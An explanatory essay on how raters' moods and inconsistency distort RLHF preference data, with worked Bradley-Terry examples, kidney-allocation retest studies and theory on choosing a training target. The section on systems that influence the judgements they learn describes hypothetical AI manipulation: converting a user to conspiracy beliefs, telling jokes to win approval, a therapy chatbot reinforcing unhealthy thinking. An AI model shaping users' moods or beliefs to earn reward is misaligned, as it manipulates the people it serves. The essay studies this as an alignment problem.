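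The last column is useful but not conclusive. She might keep the new answer because she has told her family about it and doesn't want to seem inconsistent. She might also lose a real insight when the mood fades, because she no longer remembers what struck her. A better test is to remind her, when she is calm, of what she noticed while amused. If she still thinks it counts in favour of telling the story, she has learned something by her own standards. If she can say only that it seemed fine at the time, the comedy is a more likely explanation for her new answer.

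In the retest study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, most people who reversed an answer did not say they had changed their mind after thinking about it. They may have been undecided, or something irrelevant may have influenced them on one of the two days, but two answers per person are too few to tell which. Mood experiments that test each person in only one state cannot distinguish between indecision, an irrelevant influence and a considered change of mind in any individual.

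## Training an AI system on judgements that change

The woman with the funeral story gave two answers, too few to show why they differed. AI developers usually have even less evidence, because they ask each question once. Many train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the developers then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Training therefore pushes the system to reproduce the raters' judgements, which are called the training target.

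### Learning from pairwise choices

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every option a score, and the probability that a rater picks A over B depends only on the difference *d* between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

If *d* is 0, the rater picks each option half the time. If *d* is 0.5, she picks A 62% of the time. To estimate *d* from data, developers invert the formula by taking the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(share choosing A / share choosing B), so *d* is on the log-odds scale.

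Suppose reply A helps the woman tell the funny story at the funeral and reply B advises against it. A rater has a settled preference of 0.5 for A. Amusement adds 1 to this and gloom subtracts 1, so she picks A 82% of the time when amused and 38% of the time when gloomy. The value the reward model learns therefore depends on her mood when the developers ask her.

| Answers collected while amused | Share choosing A | Learned value |
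|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | −0.50 |
| Half | 59.8% | 0.40 |
| Three-quarters | 70.8% | 0.88 |
| All | 81.8% | 1.50 |

When amusement and gloom are equally common, the learned value is 0.40 instead of 0.5. The curve in the formula flattens towards its ends, so amusement raises the share choosing A by 20 percentage points, while gloom lowers it by 24. Collecting more answers makes the estimate more precise, but it still settles near 0.40.

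Balanced variation therefore weakens the signal but leaves A ahead of B. It can still change a ranking when mood affects some replies more than others. Suppose the rater's preference for a third reply, C, over B is 0.45 in any mood. If the developers compare A and C only with B, the reward model will rank C (0.45) above A (0.40), although the rater's settled view is that A is best.

One-sided variation does more harm because it changes the preference the reward model learns. If the rater is amused every time she answers, the model learns a preference three times as strong as her settled one, and if she is gloomy every time, it learns the opposite preference.

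### Raters' states and the data they produce

Raters who work under similar conditions could end up in similar states. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to favour replies that immediately comfort and validate the user over replies that also redirect them. In one of their illustrations, raters give 20% of the answers under strain, and strain raises the chance of picking the comforting reply by 15 percentage points. If choices would otherwise be evenly split, the share favouring that reply rises from 50% to 53%, and its score rises by 0.12.

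The next stage of training can magnify this small change. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the penalty has strength λ and the model is ideally trained, a change of Δ in the score multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by e^(Δ/λ). If λ is 0.1, a change of 0.12 more than triples those odds.

Shared conditions also make a large pool of raters less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with answers correlated at 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The standard error of an evenly divided vote then rises from 1.6 percentage points to 7.2, so a chance difference between groups could easily outweigh the 3-point effect of strain. Developers who check quality by looking for agreement would not notice a shared state,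 because raters in the same state tend to agree.

All of this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no measurements of RLHF raters' states, and most of the public evidence about strain comes from people who moderate violent or abusive content. Other researchers have come only slightly closer. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, and their agreement fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became common. Tired people might well stop thinking about each text, but the study inferred fatigue from the labels, and labelling sentiment is not a moral judgement. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) considers mood and fatigue when assigning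 work, but its annotators are simulated and the researchers chose their moods.

Nobody appears to have measured raters' moods or hormones while they made moral judgements for a training set. The mood experiments make some effect on these judgements plausible, but developers cannot use the experiments to estimate its size in their own data.

There is better evidence that raters are inconsistent, whatever the cause. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets in which the same person had rated identical or very similar items on a 100-point scale. In one, PRISM, 20% of these paired ratings differed by at least 15 points. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the other, PluriHarms, a rater gave a request for instructions to sabotage a nuclear reactor the maximum harm score and gave a reworded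 version zero.

The less consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms also judged prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that the inconsistency does not average out like ordinary noise.

Strict raters may look consistent partly because of the scale, since someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, removing inconsistent raters would make the training data stricter without making it more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

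### Asking about the same kidney patients again

Researchers have to repeat the questions to find out how much moral training data would change if developers collected it twice. Boerstler and colleagues repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in expected years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work and obesity. People judged 60 pairs per session, six of which appeared in every session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The analysis covers the 52 of 82 recruits who answered at least half of the questions. For the smaller study, it covers 19 of 30.

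In the larger study, people gave their usual answer to the three easy repeated pairs about 99% of the time or more, and to the three hard pairs 86–88% of the time. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer to any repeated pair. Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason for the changes, because people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (for one hard pair, 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1). Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices. For the hard pairs, people's answers were less stable when the model gave the two patients similar scores.

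This is a problem for anyone learning from the answers, because close calls reveal the most about how a person weighs one feature against another. Active learning, a method that picks the most informative next question, is especially vulnerable. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested it on simulated people in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. The method still learned faster than random questioning when answers were only slightly noisy. But when preferences changed drastically and the cases had many features, it did no better than random questioning and sometimes worse, because it had based its questions on outdated answers.

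Boerstler and colleagues then trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people.

That comparison exaggerates the instability. When the researchers applied the same procedure to an artificial decision-maker that followed a fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs, because one session of answers is not enough to learn the rule exactly. The researchers also trained the models they used to compare different people on all of each person's sessions, which gave those models an advantage over the single-session ones. With equal data, the gap between how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with others would probably be wider.

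*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar but larger study. Patients now differed in eight features, including past violent crimes and drinking before diagnosis. The researchers planned five sessions of 60 pairs, with six pairs appearing twice in every session. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks and 404 had valid answers from at least three sessions. Only 132 completed all five.

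The results therefore describe fewer than a third of the people who started. Those who stayed may have been more conscientious than those who left, in which case the general public's judgements would be less stable than the results suggest. But some may have stayed for the pay and answered carelessly, which would make the results understate the public's stability.

On average, the 404 participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time, depending on how many features conflicted. Keswani and colleagues also checked whether models fitted to different sessions gave the same predictions. They split participants into four groups at the median of each measure.

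| Group | People | Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | Main change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 147 | Stable | Stable | Relied more on their most important feature |
| C2 | 49 | Stable | Unstable | The same, starting from a more complicated way of deciding |
| C3 | 55 | Unstable | Stable | Little change |
| C4 | 153 | Unstable | Unstable | Large changes in the weights given to features |

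The group sizes show that the two kinds of instability usually occur together. They do not indicate how common serious instability is, because the median splits put about half the sample on each side by design.

Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict people's choices. Neural networks based on the Bradley-Terry model, each trained on one person's answers, made 16 more wrong predictions per hundred for C4 than for C1. The difference was 5 per hundred for GPT-2, a small language model trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 made more errors than the neural networks in every group.

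A model can have a higher error rate without having learned the wrong values. If somebody picks one patient 80% of the time in a close case, a model that knew her preferences perfectly would still be wrong 20% of the time. Some of the gap between C1 and C4 is therefore unavoidable.

The change in errors over time is better evidence of drift, because steady random noise would not make predictions worse. For C4, errors grew with the number of questions since training in three of four analyses. The researchers' regression for models trained on the first session implies a rise of about four percentage points between the 10th and 240th questions after training. So C4's way of deciding seems to have drifted, though less than the 16-point gap might suggest.

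The two kidney studies did not measure mood, stress or hormones, so they cannot show whether such states caused any of the changes. C1 and C2 may have concentrated on one feature to save effort because they were tired, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone do not show which explanation is right, although a developer would want to ignore changes caused by fatigue and learn from those that reflect clearer priorities.

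### Whether language models shift as people do

A language model's moral answers also change with the details of a case. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 language models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, a criminal gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers then changed the description by spelling out the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with people close to the person deciding, such as family members.

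All three changes made most of the models more likely to choose the rule-breaking option, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that followed the rules more strictly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. The researchers also asked 132 people about 20 of the scenarios. Their answers shifted in the same direction, most for close relationships (12 points), followed by vivid suffering (11) and explicit benefits (8). The models' answers, on average, shifted most for explicit benefits.

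A model could also match people on the original dilemmas without shifting where they shifted. GPT-4o mini gave the majority human response, including indecision, in 65% of the original scenarios. OpenHermes, a much smaller model, did so in only 35%, yet its shifts in response to vivid suffering followed the human pattern more closely (a rank correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.50). With 20 scenarios, these correlations are very uncertain, and the two models stand out partly because the researchers listed the best match from each developer. The average shifts are more certain because they come from many more scenarios, and they are enough to show that testing a model on one version of each dilemma reveals little about how it will respond to another version.

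It is less clear that a model should shift its judgements as people do. Background music has nothing to do with the hostages, but a relationship with them might be a good reason to take a greater risk. Sauter and Schirmer also made models more or less sensitive to context by adjusting the models' internal activity, so developers may be able to choose how much a model's judgements shift. Developers would still need to know which shifts in people's judgements express their values and which are mistakes.

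### Inferring values from biased choices

One approach is to build the mistake into the model of the person, as Owain Evans and his co-authors did in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). In an example much like theirs, a man sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in, although another doughnut shop was closer to where he started. A program that assumes he plans perfectly cannot easily explain the detour. A program that allows for hyperbolic discounting can infer that he preferred the café when he set out and gave in when the doughnuts were close. It can also allow for false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed café is open.

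This works because the researchers told the program what kinds of error to look for. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that no program could learn these kinds of error from behaviour alone. Behaviour results from goals combined with a way of pursuing them, and many such combinations produce the same behaviour. The man may want doughnuts and be good at getting what he wants. He may hate doughnuts and be perfectly bad at avoiding them. Or he may have no goals and just act as he does.

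Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, does not help here, because some of the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. The same problem arises with the rater in the worked example, because her answers do not show which mood, if either, reveals her settled preference.

People still manage to understand one another because they share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Most would agree that someone who regrets the doughnut an hour later, and asks friends to walk him home another way, did not really want it. Developers can use such assumptions, but the proof means that they have to supply them and cannot present the result as something the data alone revealed. Such assumptions are harder to agree on for moods. Asking the rater which mood she trusts would help, but only if her answer does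 not depend on her mood.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider the more hopeful case of a person who starts out choosing badly and improves with experience. They prove that some methods can recover her preferences under certain assumptions about how she improves, and that no method can guarantee this in other settings. Participants who were gradually working out how to choose between kidney patients might fit those assumptions, but a rater whose answers keep shifting back and forth with her moods would not.

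### Systems that influence the judgements they learn

In the examples so far, the rater's state changed for reasons unrelated to the AI system. But a chatbot that talks to someone every day can affect her mood and eventually her opinions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a mathematical framework. In it, the way a person evaluates outcomes depends on her "cognitive state", which includes her emotions, beliefs and preferences. This state can change, and the system's actions can influence it.

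In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In his natural state he strongly objects, which is scored as −100. But seeing them turns him into a believer, who values each further exposure at +100. If the system is designed to maximise Bob's scores, each given by his values at the time, it gets −100 once and +100 every time after that, so its total is positive by the third step. It will therefore convert him whenever the interaction is expected to last long enough. They argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have much the same objective.

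Improving a user's mood could be an easier way to earn reward. In the worked example, a system rewarded whenever a user picks reply A could raise its success rate from 60% to 82% by telling a few jokes first, without making the reply any better. A reward that counts every approval equally encourages this, though whether present systems do it is a separate question.

An obvious remedy is to judge everything by the person's original preferences, so the system gains nothing by changing them. This protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if he already believes conspiracy theories when training begins, the system will keep feeding them to him because he preferred them at the start. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a client, Charlie, wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, even though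 he would have come to question them.

They compare eight possible aims. Each either rewards some kinds of influence that people would object to or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing. Their examples show that ignoring changes in people's preferences is itself a choice about which preferences count. The examples are deliberately simple, so they don't show how often real systems would behave badly.

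### Which judgement to aim at

The simplest choice is to train on a person's latest judgement. This takes account of real changes of mind, such as when the woman remembers that her uncle used to tell the story himself. But her latest judgement also reflects her mood when she made it. If she was calm on Monday and amused on Tuesday, Tuesday's answer is not better just because it came later.

Averaging over states reduces the influence of a single evening. Developers would ask each rater in several moods and at different times of day, then average the scores instead of the answers, so that balanced moods give 0.5 and not 0.40. The main objection is that an average treats every state as equally trustworthy. If the woman remembered something important only when she was amused, averaging would weaken the effect of a good reason as though it were noise. Someone would also have to decide how many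 answers given while tired or frightened to include.

A system could instead learn how judgement depends on state and give the judgement that matches the user's present state. This describes the worked example most accurately, with 1.5 for amusement and −0.5 for gloom. But a system trained this way would reflect users' moods back to them. It would tell an amused user that the story is fine when she most needed someone to mention the widow.

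It would also bring back the incentive to influence people. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) show in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a system whose goal varies with the context will still try to get into contexts where the goal is easier to satisfy, if it adds up its rewards across all of them. They suggest building systems that rank outcomes only within a given sequence of contexts and have no preference between sequences. Such a system would try to help a user who was amused or gloomy, but would have no reason to change the user's mood. They accept that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

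If no actual state deserves full trust, the target could be an idealised judgement that nobody has made yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the best-known version, coherent extrapolated volition, in 2004. Under this proposal, the AI would act on people's extrapolated wishes only where those wishes agree. Unlike averaging, this target can correct errors that all present raters share. But different ways of extrapolating may lead to different results, and reflection can settle on a view that still depends on the mood in which it took place. People would also have no independent way to check the answer, even if the system predicted that humanity would approve of something most people now find appalling.

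Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour more modest standards. They would align an assistant with the norms of its role and use people's informed preferences where possible. For example, a good speechwriter considers how the widow will take the story, even when the client is in a cheerful mood. Such norms are public, so people can debate them before anyone trains a system on them.

But somebody has to choose the norms, and that gives them a great deal of power. Researchers already make this choice in RLHF. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the researchers who built OpenAI's InstructGPT wrote that they were aligning the system "to our preferences", and they preferred raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. On that approach, a rater's mood is a source of error in carrying out the researchers' instructions. If raters are supposed to represent the public, discarding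 their answers because of their mood is much harder to justify, since elections count people's votes regardless of their mood.

Developers could also ask raters for their reasons and train the system on them. Reasons would help to show whether a judgement came from the memory of the uncle or from a leftover good mood. However, people do not always know why they chose as they did. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, the participants with the most stable answers seemed to use only a few features of the patients but reported that more features mattered.

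The remaining option is to leave the training target open. The system would treat each judgement as evidence about what people would endorse, remain uncertain between several possibilities, and accept correction later. This suits the worked example well, because nobody has to decide in advance whether a changed answer reflects learning, an irrelevant cause or indecision. Its greatest weakness, which Carroll and colleagues describe, is that a system that can influence people can also influence their corrections. The system also has to act before it is corrected, and the correction would come too late for a patient who did not get the kidney.

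An open target still seems the most defensible for hard moral cases, as long as people collect some of the corrections without the system's involvement. Developers would have to ask raters the same questions on different days and, when a rater's answer changes, show her the reasons she gave before. That is expensive, but Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated questions would be informative. In the kidney studies, nearly all the instability was in the close calls, so developers could leave easy questions out of the set.
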